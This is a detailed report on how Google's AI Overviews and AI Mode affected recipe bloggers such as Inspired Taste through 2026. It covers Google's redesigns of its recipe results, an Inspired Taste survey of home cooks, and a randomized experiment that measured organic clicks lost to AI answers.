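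Google has made a more substantial argument about quality. John Mueller, who speaks for Google to website owners, said in July 2025 that clicks from pages with AI Overviews are "of higher quality", because those visitors are more likely to spend longer on the site. That may well be true, but the average visit can get longer without any reader becoming more interested. Suppose a recipe page gets 100 visitors, of whom half stay for four minutes and half for one, an average of two and a half minutes. If 40 of the one-minute visitors then get what they need from the AI answer and don't click, the average among the remaining 60 rises to three and a half minutes, although nobody is staying longer and the page has lost 40 visits.

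Readers who stay longer can see more ads, so each remaining visit might earn somewhat more. But Google hasn't shown that the gain is large enough to make up for the clicks recipe sites have lost.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said on a Wall Street Journal podcast in October 2025 that Google cares about the health of the web "more than anybody else" because its product depends on it. Gallagher made nearly the same argument on NPR, warning that AI models would have nothing to learn from if recipe sites disappeared. They are probably both right about the web as a whole, but Google could lose many individual banana bread recipes before its answers got noticeably worse, so this shared interest does little to protect any one blogger.

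Google said very little in public about the specific complaint that winter. Gallagher wrote on 21 December that he was still waiting to hear from Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, about the missing citations.

### Inspired Taste's survey of home cooks

In May 2026, Inspired Taste published a survey of 2,008 Americans that asked where they look for recipe ideas. PPC Land reported these results:

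| Source of recipe ideas | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Food blogs and websites | 48% |
| YouTube | 40% |
| Family recipes and traditions | 31% |
| Printed cookbooks | 27% |
| TikTok | 22% |
| AI, used deliberately | 12% |

Inspired Taste advertised this as home cooks being "300% more likely" to turn to food blogs than to AI, or four times as likely. PPC Land wrote that blogs were far more trusted, but these figures measure where people say they look, not how much they trust those sources.

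Inspired Taste has an obvious interest in the survey's results. It competes with AI recipes for readers, and a marketing agency sent out the press release. It was also preparing a cookbook whose selling point is human testing. In July 2026 it offered three home cooks $2,000 each to try five unpublished recipes for the book, and PPC Land described the survey as the commercial argument for that project. This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the site acknowledged that people may not do what they say they do. It had also corrected some of its percentages in April.

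The stated 2% margin of error covers only the chance variation from asking 2,008 people instead of everyone, not the effect of the question's wording, which matters more here. The 12% are people who said they would use AI on purpose. Someone who types "banana bread recipe" into Google and follows the AI Overview hasn't chosen AI, and would reasonably answer that they use food websites. The Gallaghers complain that Google puts AI recipes in front of people who were looking for something else, and this question would miss most of those people.

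Other surveys got much higher numbers by asking about more activities. Attest's *AI in the food industry* found that 63.8% of consumers in the United States and Britain had used AI tools for something related to food. Utah State University mentions a study in which 74% of people aged 18 to 24 used AI tools for meal planning, recipe suggestions and grocery shopping. Someone who once asked a chatbot for a shopping list could be counted in Attest's 63.8% but not in Inspired Taste's 12%.

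## The March 2026 update: links to recipe sites for meal ideas

Google had been testing changes to its recipe results for months before the March update, mostly on the ordinary results page. It said little about them in public, so the evidence comes from bloggers and search consultants who posted screenshots of new layouts. Search Engine Roundtable has reported on many of these tests, including interactive AI Overviews for recipes in May 2025 and different sizes of recipe card that October. A layout that one person sees during a test may never reach most users.

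### Earlier changes to recipe results

On 4 October 2025, Inspired Taste saw a results page with recipe cards at the top and a shorter AI Overview that gave only the basics of the dish. The site wrote, "This is much better Google," and found the same layout on a branded search the next day. Barry Schwartz, who runs Search Engine Roundtable, was able to reproduce the layout and expected it to bring sites more clicks than the existing design. But Bloomberg published the bloggers' complaints seven weeks later, so Google had evidently not given everyone the new layout.

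The next sign of improvement came on 30 December. Search Engine Roundtable noted that Glenn Gabe had repeated several of the searches the Gallaghers had publicised and found no Frankenstein recipes. These searches were a poor sample because the Gallaghers had been showing them to Google executives for weeks, and Google could have corrected only those.

A broader change appeared on 21 January 2026. Adam Gallagher searched in a private browser window to keep his account history from affecting the results, and consistently got recipe cards for general searches such as "lemon chicken thighs". For "inspired taste pork loin", the AI Overview had moved further down the page and listed only the key ingredients, which was not enough to cook from. It still did not reliably cite the recipe page on his site. Schwartz saw the same results, but Search Engine Roundtable reported that other people did not,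 and that Google had removed the Overview from some recipe searches.

The wording of a search could also affect what people saw. Search Engine Journal's *Recipe Intent Keywords Are Triggering Google AI Overviews* describes Overviews appearing on searches that implied a recipe without using the word, while searches that included "recipe" brought up the normal listings. If that pattern held, "lemon chicken thighs" and "lemon chicken thighs recipe" would produce different pages, and two bloggers who used different wording could disagree about whether Google had fixed the problem.

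The January layout came closest to what the bloggers wanted, because readers could open a recipe with one click and the Overview left out the method. But it applied only to the ordinary results page. A week later, AI Mode gave Gabe the wrong key lime pie recipe and showed link cards beside it.

In February, Google tested links inside the AI text itself. Tom Critchlow, a search specialist, found clickable dish names in AI Mode. Each opened a panel with another AI Overview at the top, along with facts about the dish and search results. A reader who wanted a recipe site therefore had to go through two pieces of AI writing to find one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Links In Recipe AI Overviews* (2026) reports Gallagher's reaction to the test, which he had not managed to reproduce. He was pleased to see links at all. But some of the examples Critchlow had shown him started from a full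 AI recipe, and Gallagher said he couldn't support any design that did. Others started from a list of recipe ideas, which bothered him less.

### What Google launched on 4 March

The version that started from a list of ideas closely resembles what Google launched about two weeks later. Google's Robby Stein announced the update on X on 4 March and said it was a response to feedback on recipe results in AI Mode. In his example, a user asks for "easy dinners for two" and AI Mode suggests dishes. Tapping a dish shows a short overview and links to relevant recipe sites, so it takes a second tap to reach a site.

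Roger Montti tried similar searches for Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates AI Recipe Results To Send More Traffic* and found the feature harder to use than Stein's description suggests. The answer began with a text summary, and he had to scroll down to reach the pictures of dishes. When he clicked one, a panel opened on the right with recipe images, a summary and a link to the recipe site. But the pictures looked like decoration, and he doubted that people would realise they could click them. This was only one person trying a few searches, but it shows a real risk that people will miss the recipe links because they never open the panel.

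These links also differed from the ones Nick Fox had promised in December. PPC Land reported that Fox's links would appear within AI Mode's text, each with a short explanation of why it might be worth opening. Readers would see them without first tapping a dish.

The March design could also change which pages on a recipe site get visits. Many food blogs publish round-ups, such as a list of 30 easy dinners with a link to each recipe. On the ordinary results page, a round-up is a natural match for "easy dinners for two". AI Mode's list of dishes serves the same purpose, so a blog might lose visits to its round-up and gain some to a single recipe. The blog would then probably get fewer page views even with the same number of visitors, because people who open a round-up often go on to open one of its recipes. Nobody has published figures showing whether this happened.

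Stein also said that Google planned to show details such as cook time on more recipe results, because testers had found them useful for choosing a recipe. He gave no date and no results from the testing. Recipe markup already includes cook time, so Google would not need a model to write it. A time taken from markup would belong to a recipe that somebody had published as a whole, unlike a time in a blended recipe. Showing cook times could bring a site some visits, since a person with half an hour to make dinner has a good reason to open a recipe marked "25 minutes". A site could also lose visits from people who see "90 minutes" and decide not to click.

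"We know there's more work to be done on this," Stein wrote. The next announced change came at the end of June, when Google put recipe links at the top of relevant answers, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts Recipe Links At Top Of AI Mode Responses* reported.

The bloggers' complaints may not have been the only reason for the new panel. On 5 March, Sachin Patel, an X user, posted a similar feature for non-recipe results. Some versions showed a product's stock status, reviews and delivery time. Search Engine Roundtable suggested that Google might be testing the same design more widely. If so, Google might have built the panel anyway, and the complaints might have affected only how soon recipes got it or how many recipe links it contained.

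### Searches for ideas and searches for one recipe

Stein's example was a search by someone who hadn't chosen a dish. His announcement did not mention people who already know what they want to cook.

| Search | What the person has already chosen | Did the 4 March announcement cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "easy dinners for two" | The occasion | Yes |
| "lemon chicken thighs" | The dish | Not mentioned |
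| "inspired taste pork loin" | The dish and the site | Not mentioned |

Adding links to results for meal ideas is relatively easy for Google. A list of ten dinners doesn't tell users how to cook them, so they need a recipe next, and a link provides one. But when someone searches for a specific recipe, AI Mode can generate the full recipe, which leaves little need for a link. Leaving out part of the recipe would make the links more useful but make AI Mode less convenient for anyone who wants to start cooking.

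Nearly all the bloggers' examples involved a particular dish, such as key lime pie, pho, banana bread or meatballs. The March update therefore changed the kind of search they had complained about least. It could still help them a lot if many people look for dinner ideas in AI Mode, but Google hasn't said how common those searches are.

A search for meal ideas can also turn into a request for one recipe. A user who likes the look of a dish on AI Mode's list can tap it and choose a site, or can type "give me the recipe" as a follow-up. Nothing in Stein's announcement rules out AI Mode answering that follow-up in full.

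Search Engine Journal described the update as an attempt to fix Frankenstein recipes by making links easier to reach. Stein stated a narrower aim, to "better connect people with recipe creators on the web", and did not mention blended recipes, wrong quantities or recipes under the wrong site's name. The next day, Search Engine Roundtable doubted that the update would fix Frankenstein recipes. It said the links might bring recipe sites more clicks, but was unsure how many.

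### The bloggers' reply and the AI Mode recipe box

Inspired Taste answered Stein in four posts on the day of the announcement. It called its main demand, an end to full AI recipes by default, "by far, the highest priority" and attached a recording of a branded search it had made minutes earlier. It applied this demand to AI Overviews as well as AI Mode, which suggests the January improvement had not reached every search or had not lasted.

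The last post called on Google to remove AI Overviews that compete directly with recipe sites, again especially in branded searches. It quoted Google's defence that Overviews are a helpful starting point, but that defence hardly applies to someone who has already chosen a site's recipe.

Rajan Patel of Google replied, "Really appreciate the feedback." He made no commitments on Google's behalf, but this was still more of a public response than the Gallaghers had received in December.

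By the next day, the Gallaghers reported that things had got worse. Over the previous 24 to 48 hours, they had started seeing a new box for continuing in AI Mode on Google's ordinary results page, even on branded searches. They said that AI Mode's full recipes now used more of the site's photos and videos without their permission. They added that Google would treat any other site that did this as committing "scaled content abuse", its term for mass-producing pages mainly to rank well in search, with little value for readers. The comparison is a fair way to put the complaint, but the policy covers websites in Google's results, not the answers Google writes itself.

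Search Engine Roundtable described the box as a test and wondered whether Google wanted to bring more people to the new recipe feature in AI Mode. Google did not explain the test. The two changes could work against each other. Adding links to AI Mode should increase visits per AI Mode search, but the box moves people away from a page that probably sends sites more visitors than AI Mode does.

Suppose that half of the searches for dinner ideas on the ordinary results page lead to a recipe site, compared with a tenth of those in AI Mode. These rates are invented for illustration.

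| Situation | Searches on the ordinary page | Searches in AI Mode | Visits to recipe sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 900, of which 50% lead to a visit | 100, of which 10% lead to a visit | 460 |
| New links double AI Mode's rate | 900, of which 50% lead to a visit | 100, of which 20% lead to a visit | 470 |
| The box also moves 100 searches to AI Mode | 800, of which 50% lead to a visit | 200, of which 20% lead to a visit | 440 |

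In this example, recipe sites get fewer visits than before, even though AI Mode sends them visitors at twice the earlier rate. The loss would be larger for searches for one recipe, where the new links did not apply, because AI Mode's rate would stay at 10% and total visits would fall from 460 to 420. The box would not reduce visits if AI Mode sent sites as many visitors per search as the ordinary page does, but Google has not published either rate for recipes.

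### What Google did not disclose

Stein wrote that the feature was available "starting today" but did not name any countries or languages. AI Mode was already available around the world by then, so the update could have reached all of its users or only Americans searching in English. Montti's trial shows that it worked for at least one person outside Google. Stein also did not say how often a search for meal ideas would show tappable dishes, or what share of recipe searches are for ideas.

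Google also gave no figures for clicks, either as a forecast in March or as a result later, and bloggers could not easily work them out. When someone follows a link, the browser normally sends the new site a referrer, which identifies the page the visitor came from. In the week of the announcement, Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported that links in AI Mode's sidebar did not pass a referrer and that Google was going to fix this. Without one, a site's analytics usually count the visit as "direct", as if the reader had typed in the address. If the links in the new recipe panel had the same fault, a blogger could have gained readers from the update without knowing where they came from.

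Comparing traffic before and after 4 March would not help much either. Google's rankings were unusually volatile that week, according to the same report, so a recipe page could have gained or lost visits for reasons unrelated to AI Mode. The recipe box also appeared at almost the same time as the new links, so a blogger would have to separate their effects.

By October, Google had changed its links in AI Mode and AI Overviews several more times. In *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, Schwartz (2026) called the latest change the "umpteenth" and wrote that Google's efforts to bring sites more clicks from AI search seemed to keep failing. He has followed these changes closely, but this was his impression of AI search as a whole, not a measurement, so it is only weak evidence that the March recipe links failed.

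## The June 2026 update: recipe links at the top of the answer

On 30 June 2026, Google announced another redesign of recipe results in AI Mode. It put a row of recipe cards above the AI-written text so that people see links to recipe sites first. Each card shows a photograph of the dish, the creator's name, the rating and the number of ingredients. Robby Stein announced the change on X and called it a "new visual treatment" that would make recipe pages easier to discover and visit. He presented it as a continuation of the work he had mentioned in March.

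Android Authority's *Google tweaks AI Mode to highlight recipe creators* (2026) described the row as a carousel, which users can swipe sideways. Search Engine Roundtable noticed that it looked like a test from earlier the same week, in which Google placed a row of news stories inside AI Overviews. Google may therefore have adapted a general layout for recipes, as it may have done with the March panel.

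### How the June version differs from the March one

| | 4 March | 30 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which searches trigger it | Searches for meal ideas, such as "easy dinners for two" | Searches for a recipe, including some branded searches, but only for some recipes |
| Where the links sit | In a panel that opens when the user taps a dish | In a row above the AI text |
| What the links show | Recipe images and a short overview beside the link | Photograph, creator's name, rating and number of ingredients |
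| Whether a full AI recipe follows | Not in the list of ideas itself, but AI Mode still gave one for many searches for a particular dish | Often, directly below the cards |

The biggest difference is that the June cards can also appear when someone searches for a dish they have already chosen, as in nearly all the bloggers' examples. But Schwartz wrote in *Google makes recipes in AI Mode more publisher friendly* that Google had added the new details for "some recipes". Google did not say how many, or why some recipes would get a card and others would not.

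The new position removes the first of the two taps that the March version required. A card with a name and a star rating also looks much more like a search result than the March pictures did, so people are probably more likely to realise they can open it. Stein gave no click figures to confirm this.

The creator's name is the most useful addition for bloggers who want credit, because it appears on a link to their own page. The number of ingredients is more useful to cooks, who may prefer a recipe with fewer ingredients on a weeknight. Stein did not list the cook times that Google had planned in March, but the list contained only examples, so some cards may include them.

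An ingredient count could occasionally expose a bad AI recipe. The AI version of the Gallaghers' key lime pie left out the cream, zest and sugar, so an accurate card for the original would show up to three more ingredients than the AI's list below it. But few cooks would compare the two, and the count wouldn't reveal the extra can of condensed milk, because condensed milk counts as one ingredient regardless of the amount.

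### What Inspired Taste thought of it

Inspired Taste wrote that it "sincerely" appreciated the update and called it "a big step in the right direction", but it objected to the full AI recipe that still appeared by default below the cards. It wrote that in many cases the text "boldly instructs users that the full AI recipe is our official recipe" and tells them to follow it.

That wording could defeat much of the cards' purpose. A cook who searches for Inspired Taste's pork loin sees a card with the site's name and photograph that links correctly to the real recipe. If the text below then offers the site's "official" recipe, the cook has little reason to tap the card.

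The site also complained that AI recipes ranged from "verbatim plagiarism" to "wildly inaccurate representations" of its recipes, videos and photos. A more accurate model could reduce the inaccuracies but might increase the plagiarism, since the surest way to get a recipe's quantities right is to copy them. Removing the full recipe would address both problems, which helps explain why the Gallaghers keep asking for that rather than better AI recipes.

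Search Engine Roundtable's report ended with the remark that the results were at least "less Frankensteined up these days". If so, AI Mode was blending recipes less often by mid-2026, though it still gave complete ones. But the remark was only an impression, and it is hard to reconcile with Inspired Taste's complaint about wildly inaccurate recipes unless errors had become rarer but had not disappeared.

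Most of the published criticism comes from this one site. Android Authority's headline said "food writers remain wary", but the article quoted only one critic, an unnamed commenter whose words match Inspired Taste's reply. Inspired Taste didn't say how many searches it based "many cases" on, and it had had about a day at most to try the new layout. Schwartz, who doesn't run a recipe site, was more positive. He thought more clickable links could improve relations between Google and publishers, and he expected the changes to help reduce "AI recipe slop". But the cards don't remove any of that text, so they can reduce its effect only if people open a card instead of reading on.

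Rajan Patel, whom PPC Land identifies as Google's vice president of search engineering, also responded on 30 June. He said his team was listening to feedback and would keep improving its AI features to connect people with "the best of the web". He did not say Google would stop giving full recipes.

Adam Gallagher had more time to test the cards before he updated his post about AI recipes on 15 July. He acknowledged that Google was experimenting with more links and that the cards now appeared above some AI Mode answers, but wrote that the most likely response to a recipe search was still a full AI recipe that drew on his site's text, photos and videos. He said the same of AI Overviews, which suggests that the shorter Overviews he had seen in January had not become the norm. He also wrote that the AI text often appeared above the normal link to his recipe, even when the search named the site.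 He did not publish a sample of searches, so "most likely" was his own judgement.

#### The layout that appeared once

Gallagher's post also described a better answer, which had links to creators and an overview of the dish but no full recipe. This is almost exactly what he has been asking for, and it resembles the layout that he and Schwartz saw on the ordinary results page in January. But the site could not get the same answer when it repeated the search.

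Google may have been testing the layout on a small share of searches, as it often does. Or the model may have happened to write a shorter answer that time, without anyone at Google choosing the layout. One sighting isn't enough to tell which. It does show that AI Mode can answer a recipe search without giving the whole recipe, so Google could meet the Gallaghers' main demand without inventing anything new if it decided that a less complete answer was acceptable to its users.

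### How a recipe's details may reach a card

Google has not explained where it gets the details shown on the cards. The most likely source is recipe markup, which most recipe sites write in a format called JSON-LD. The markup for a banana bread recipe might contain the URL of a photo, the author's name, an average rating of 4.8 and a list of nine ingredients.

On 4 December 2026, at its Search Central Live event in Zurich, Google showed a slide about how markup gets into AI Mode answers. Southern (2026), in *Google: Schema Feeds Indexing Pipelines, Not AI Mode Directly*, reported that AI Mode does not read the raw JSON-LD when somebody asks a question. The markup first goes into "indexed entities". An entity is a distinct thing that Google stores information about, such as a person, business or product. Dobler (2026), in *AI Mode: Google liest JSON-LD nicht direkt aus der Seite*, gave the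 same account in German, based on the same slide.

Applied to the banana bread recipe, the process would look like this:

| Step | What happens | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | The blogger publishes the recipe with markup for its photo, author, rating and ingredients | Common practice on recipe sites |
| Indexing | Google reads the page and stores details from the markup as part of an indexed entity | Google's slide, which covers markup in general |
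| Question | Someone asks AI Mode for banana bread, and it uses indexed information without reading the page's raw markup | Google's slide |
| Card | Google selects the recipe and fills in the card from the stored details | Inference |

The inference about cards rests mainly on how well their details match recipe markup, which has standard labels for an image, an author, a rating and a list of ingredients. It has none for the number of ingredients, but Google could count the items in the list. Google could instead take the same facts from the visible page, usually with the same result, because it asks site owners to make their markup match what readers see.

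Google described its shopping results in similar terms at the same event. According to Aleyda Solis's notes, collected in *Google Search Central Live 2026 Event Tweets* (Schwartz, 2026), Google builds those results from markup, product codes and data that shops supply, and now has more than 50 billion product listings. This makes it more plausible that recipe cards use stored data too. But shops can send Google a regular feed of their products, while a recipe blogger normally has to wait for Google to revisit the page.

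If recipe cards do work this way, a blogger who corrects an error in the markup would not see the card change until Google reindexed the page. A recipe that lists "salt and pepper" on one line would also appear to have one fewer ingredient than the same recipe with them on separate lines.

This could also explain how a correct card can appear above an incorrect recipe. Google may fill in the card from stored facts about one page, while the model generates the text below from several pages and its training data. The author's name and rating would then be right even if the baking time underneath belonged to another recipe.

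The slide describes an indirect route through which markup, once Google has indexed it, can still influence an AI Mode answer, although Southern's headline could give bloggers the impression that markup has no effect. Google has not said how closely the model has to follow the stored details when it writes a recipe.

### General link changes from August to November

Google continued to change the links in its AI answers after June, but it did not design these changes for recipes. *Google Brings Developing-Topic Link Carousels To AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that on 25 August Google added carousels for developing topics to AI Mode, with links to timely articles and to the outlets that users had chosen as Preferred Sources. These carousels suit news much better than food, because an old recipe is not a developing topic, though a food magazine might appear in one after a product recall.

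The most extensive changes came on 15 October. In Google's announcement, Budaraju (2026), in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, promised clearer links and more context about sources in both AI Mode and AI Overviews. Schwartz listed the main changes:

- Google added more links to AI answers and placed some of them higher up.
- For some searches, it would show one or two links to the "right web page".
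- It expanded the carousels of timely articles to more countries and languages.
- It gave links to related articles a more prominent design.
- It began testing clickable creator and publisher names on videos in AI Mode.

The "right web page" links could help recipe sites most, because such a link near the top of a branded search would meet one of the Gallaghers' smaller demands. But Schwartz's example was about an airline refund, and Google did not say whether branded recipe searches would get these links. The clickable names on videos are less promising for sites like Inspired Taste, which publishes many cooking videos. The names lead first to a profile page on Google, so viewers must click again to reach the creator's own site.

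In November, Google began adding a "Dive Deeper" section to AI Mode, with blue links, small pictures and a description of what each article offers. It appears below the AI answer, whereas the June recipe cards appear above it. Keverenge (2026) pointed out in *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode* that people who already have what they came for may never scroll that far. This is a particular problem for recipes. A cook who already has the ingredients and steps for banana bread may want the original page's photographs or readers' comments, but doesn't need them to start baking. In Gabe's example, by contrast, a search about Anthropic's stock market debut led to an interview with its chief executive and an article on its falling share price, both of which could add to a summary.

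#### Changes that kept people in AI Mode

In July, Google also connected AI Mode to the grocery delivery service Instacart so that users could compile shopping lists, as Tate (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode now integrates with Canva, YouTube Music and Instacart*. A cook may now be able to go from a full AI recipe to buying the ingredients without visiting a recipe site.

By the end of August, some AI Overviews on desktop were opening at full length, with an "Ask anything" box that led to AI Mode. People previously had to click "Show more" to see this box (Kerns, 2026, *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*). Google had not announced the change, and neither Kerns nor the search consultant who spotted it said how often it affected recipes. For a recipe search, a longer Overview would push the ordinary links further down the page.

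In September, Google added ordinary-looking links at the bottom of some AI Overviews that opened AI Mode instead of a website. *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages* (Schwartz, 2026) described them as prompts for follow-up questions. Someone looking for a recipe site could easily tap one by mistake. Counting all the links in an AI answer can therefore overstate how many lead outside Google.

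Recipe bloggers still can't measure the combined effect of these changes. Google offers site owners reports on how their pages perform in its AI features, but in October those reports did not include clicks, so bloggers couldn't use them to find out how many people opened their recipe cards. When Schwartz asked for that data, Google replied that it would "introduce additional metrics over time".

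### Recipe answers in late 2026

Gallagher's July post appears to be the latest detailed account of what AI Mode shows for recipe searches. According to the post, someone who searches for a dish may see a row of recipe cards, but will most likely also get a full AI recipe. Since November, some answers may also have "Dive Deeper" links at the bottom. The changes Google announced between August and November did not include ending full recipes.

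Since AI Mode moved to Gemini 4 in November, the text of its answers may have changed more than the layout, because the new model could copy sources more closely or leave out more of the cooking steps.

The March feature may also be reaching more people than it did at first. According to Solis's notes, Google said in Zurich that "brainstorming" queries were growing 30% faster in AI Mode in the United States, though the notes don't include the basis for comparison. "Easy dinners for two" is one such query, but the figure covers every subject, not just food.

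## The experiment that measured clicks lost to AI answers

Bloggers can't randomly choose which searchers see AI answers, but Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University did so without Google's help in an experiment in January and February 2026. They used a browser extension that removed AI Overviews from some people's search results and left them in place for others. They released their first draft, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), in April and revised it in June.

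### How the experiment worked

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension checked their recent browsing history to exclude people who rarely searched or who used the computer mostly for paid surveys. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening, 1,065 entered the experiment, according to PPC Land. The researchers also excluded 19 people who rate search results for Google, because their searches would not have resembled anyone else's.

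Software then put each person into one of three groups at random for two weeks.

| Group | People | What they saw when they searched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 396 | Google as usual, including any AI Overview |
| Hidden Overviews | 374 | The same page without the Overview, with the links moved up to fill the gap |
| AI Mode | 295 | AI Mode for every search |

Most earlier studies compared searches that produced an Overview with searches that didn't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), for example, found that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. But Google decides which searches get an Overview, and people might click less on those searches anyway. Someone who asks how many tablespoons are in a cup just wants a number, with or without an Overview. Agarwal and Sen avoided this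 problem by having their extension record when Google tried to show an Overview, even when the extension hid it, so they could compare the same kinds of search in both groups.

Searches for which Google had no Overview to show provide a check on the experiment. The extension changed nothing on those searches, so the control group and the hidden-Overviews group should have clicked equally often. A gap would have suggested that people in one group were more inclined to click anyway, or that the extension was affecting people in some other way. In the April draft, the control group made 0.63 organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to other sites) per search of this kind and the hidden-Overviews group made 0.66, a difference that chance could easily explain.

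More than 95% of people in both groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change to their search results or weren't sure. After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the treatments. People who now saw Overviews clicked less and those who had lost them clicked more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. A difference between the people in the two groups is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

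The sample was smaller than the roughly 1,500 people Agarwal and Sen (2026) had planned for in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, which they registered before collecting data. They had calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks, so the shortfall does little harm to the main result. It matters more when they divide the searches into smaller categories.

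### Clicks per 1,000 searches

Google tried to show an Overview on about 42% of searches. The table covers only those searches and gives results per 1,000. In a zero-click search, the person opens no outside site from the unpaid results.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden | Effect of showing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organic clicks, April draft | 380 | 610 | 230 fewer (38%) |
| Zero-click searches, April draft | 720 | 540 | 180 more (33%) |
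| Organic clicks, June revision | 370 | 620 | 250 fewer (39.8%) |
| Zero-click searches, June revision | 730 | 540 | 190 more (34.5%) |

The June percentages are the current result. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), presented at a seminar in July, gives the same two figures. Both percentages come from unrounded data, so they differ slightly from what the rounded counts would give.

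The same gap produces a different percentage depending on the starting point. Going from 610 clicks to 380 is a fall of 38%, because 230 is 38% of 610. Going from 380 back to 610 is a rise of about 60%, because 230 is 60% of 380. With the June figures, a fall of 39.8% corresponds to a rise of 66%. If Overviews cut a publisher's clicks by 40%, removing them would therefore raise clicks on those searches by much more than 40%. One sentence in Search Engine Journal's report on the revision reverses the finding, describing outbound clicks as increasing when Overviews are shown.

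In the April draft, the share of zero-click searches rose from 54% to 72%, an increase of 18 percentage points, or a third. Calling this a 33-point rise would be a similar mistake.

With an Overview, 280 of the 1,000 searches led to at least one organic click, and those 280 produced 380 clicks, or about 1.4 each. Without one, 460 searches produced 610 clicks, or about 1.3 each. The loss therefore came from people who no longer clicked on anything, while those who did click opened about as many pages as before.

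#### The effect across all searches

The 40% loss applies only to searches with an Overview. The headline of *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), an opinion piece that cites the experiment, omits that condition. The overall loss is much smaller. Out of 1,000 searches, about 420 would show an Overview and 580 would not. At the April rates, the 420 produce 160 clicks when Overviews are shown and 256 when they are hidden, while the other 580 produce about 365 either way. The total falls from 621 to 525, about 15%. Agarwal and Sen's direct comparison of the two groups gives 19%, because the hidden-Overviews group also clicked slightly more on searches that would not have shown an Overview anyway. The overall loss will grow if Google shows Overviews on more searches.

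Google says that people search more because of AI Overviews, which could make up for some of the lost clicks. The experiment did not confirm this. Over two weeks, people in the control group made 98 searches on average, and those without Overviews made about five fewer, but the data are compatible with no difference or with a drop of around 20. Total clicks are a more useful measure because they already include the effect of any change in how often people searched. On searches that triggered an Overview, the average person made about 16 organic clicks when Overviews were visible and between 23 and 24 when they were hidden, so any extra searching was not enough to replace the lost clicks.

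### Which searches lost clicks

The June revision divided searches by type, which the April draft had not done. PPC Land reported that 71% of searches were informational (to learn something), 18% were navigational (to reach a particular site), and 12% were transactional (to buy or book something). Hiding the Overview raised clicks by 0.26 per informational search but had no measurable effect on clicks for the other two types.

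Overviews may still reduce clicks on navigational and transactional searches. According to Search Engine Journal, Overviews appeared on 53% of informational searches but only 15% of navigational and 6% of transactional ones. The revised paper covers 68,089 searches, so by those shares only about 500 were transactional searches with an Overview, too few to reveal a moderate effect.

"Banana bread recipe" is presumably an informational search, the group with the clearest losses. "Inspired taste pork loin" is harder to classify. It names a site, so it may count as navigational. Most navigational searches are for something an Overview can't replace, such as Gmail, but a full AI recipe can replace the page the cook was looking for. The experiment is therefore least informative about the branded searches that upset the Gallaghers most.

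#### Overviews at the top of the page

Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the results, where more than 80% of them appeared. On those searches, people averaged 0.32 organic clicks per search with the Overview and 0.60 without it. When the Overview was lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69, so hiding it made almost no difference.

Agarwal and Sen describe the first of these gaps as an 88% increase in clicks when the Overview disappears. That is equivalent to a 47% decrease when the Overview is present, which is comparable with the 38% decrease for Overviews in general. Comparing the 88% with the 38% can make the top position look more than twice as harmful as Overviews in general.

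The page in first place lost the most visits. Its clicks per search fell by about half, from 0.23 to 0.12, when an Overview appeared above it. Ahrefs' *New Research* reported a similar loss of 58% for first-place pages. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, compared 150,000 search terms that had Overviews with 150,000 informational ones that didn't, so some of the 58% may reflect differences between the two sets. An earlier Ahrefs estimate of 34.5% also measured lost clicks on first-place pages, so it isn't comparable to the experiment's 34.5% rise in zero-click searches.

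Google chose where to put each Overview, and the researchers did not vary it, so the position result does not show that moving Overviews down the page would solve the problem. Google may use a lower position when it expects people to want a particular page, and those people might click past an Overview wherever it was.

Among people whose Overviews were hidden, the first result got 0.31 clicks per search when Google would have placed the Overview lower down, but only 0.23 when the Overview would have been on top. Nobody in that group could see an Overview, so the searches themselves must have differed. To measure the effect of position, researchers would have to show the same Overview at the top to some people and lower down to others. The experiment gives reason to think that Google's January test of lower Overviews on recipe searches would help bloggers, but it doesn't show how much.

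### Satisfaction and click quality

At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked people to rate their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The control group and the hidden-Overviews group gave almost identical scores, around 4 out of 5 on each question. There was no sign in these ratings that Overviews improved searching enough to justify the 40% loss of clicks.

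The survey could detect a large change, because people in the AI Mode group gave scores about one point lower, but it could have missed a small convenience. Agarwal acknowledged in Seufert's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, a podcast interview, that someone might save a few seconds on a search and not remember it two weeks later. Radsch's headline claim that Overviews "Give Users Nothing" goes further than a survey of this kind can support. The researchers also didn't check whether people with Overviews got more accurate answers.

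The experiment also bears on Google's argument that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, which John Mueller had made in July 2025. The following month, Reid (2025) wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total organic clicks had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She also wrote that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than before, meaning clicks where the user doesn't quickly go back to the results. She accepted that people may not click after a simple question such as the date of the next full moon, but argued that on many other questions they still click to learn more. Google published no figures with the post.

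In the June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested the part about quality. If Overviews mainly remove visits from people who would have left at once, hiding Overviews should bring those visits back and lower the average quality. They measured how often people returned to the results page, how often a visit ended within ten seconds without any interaction, and how long people stayed. None of the three differed measurably between the groups. In both groups, about four in ten clicks led back to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds.

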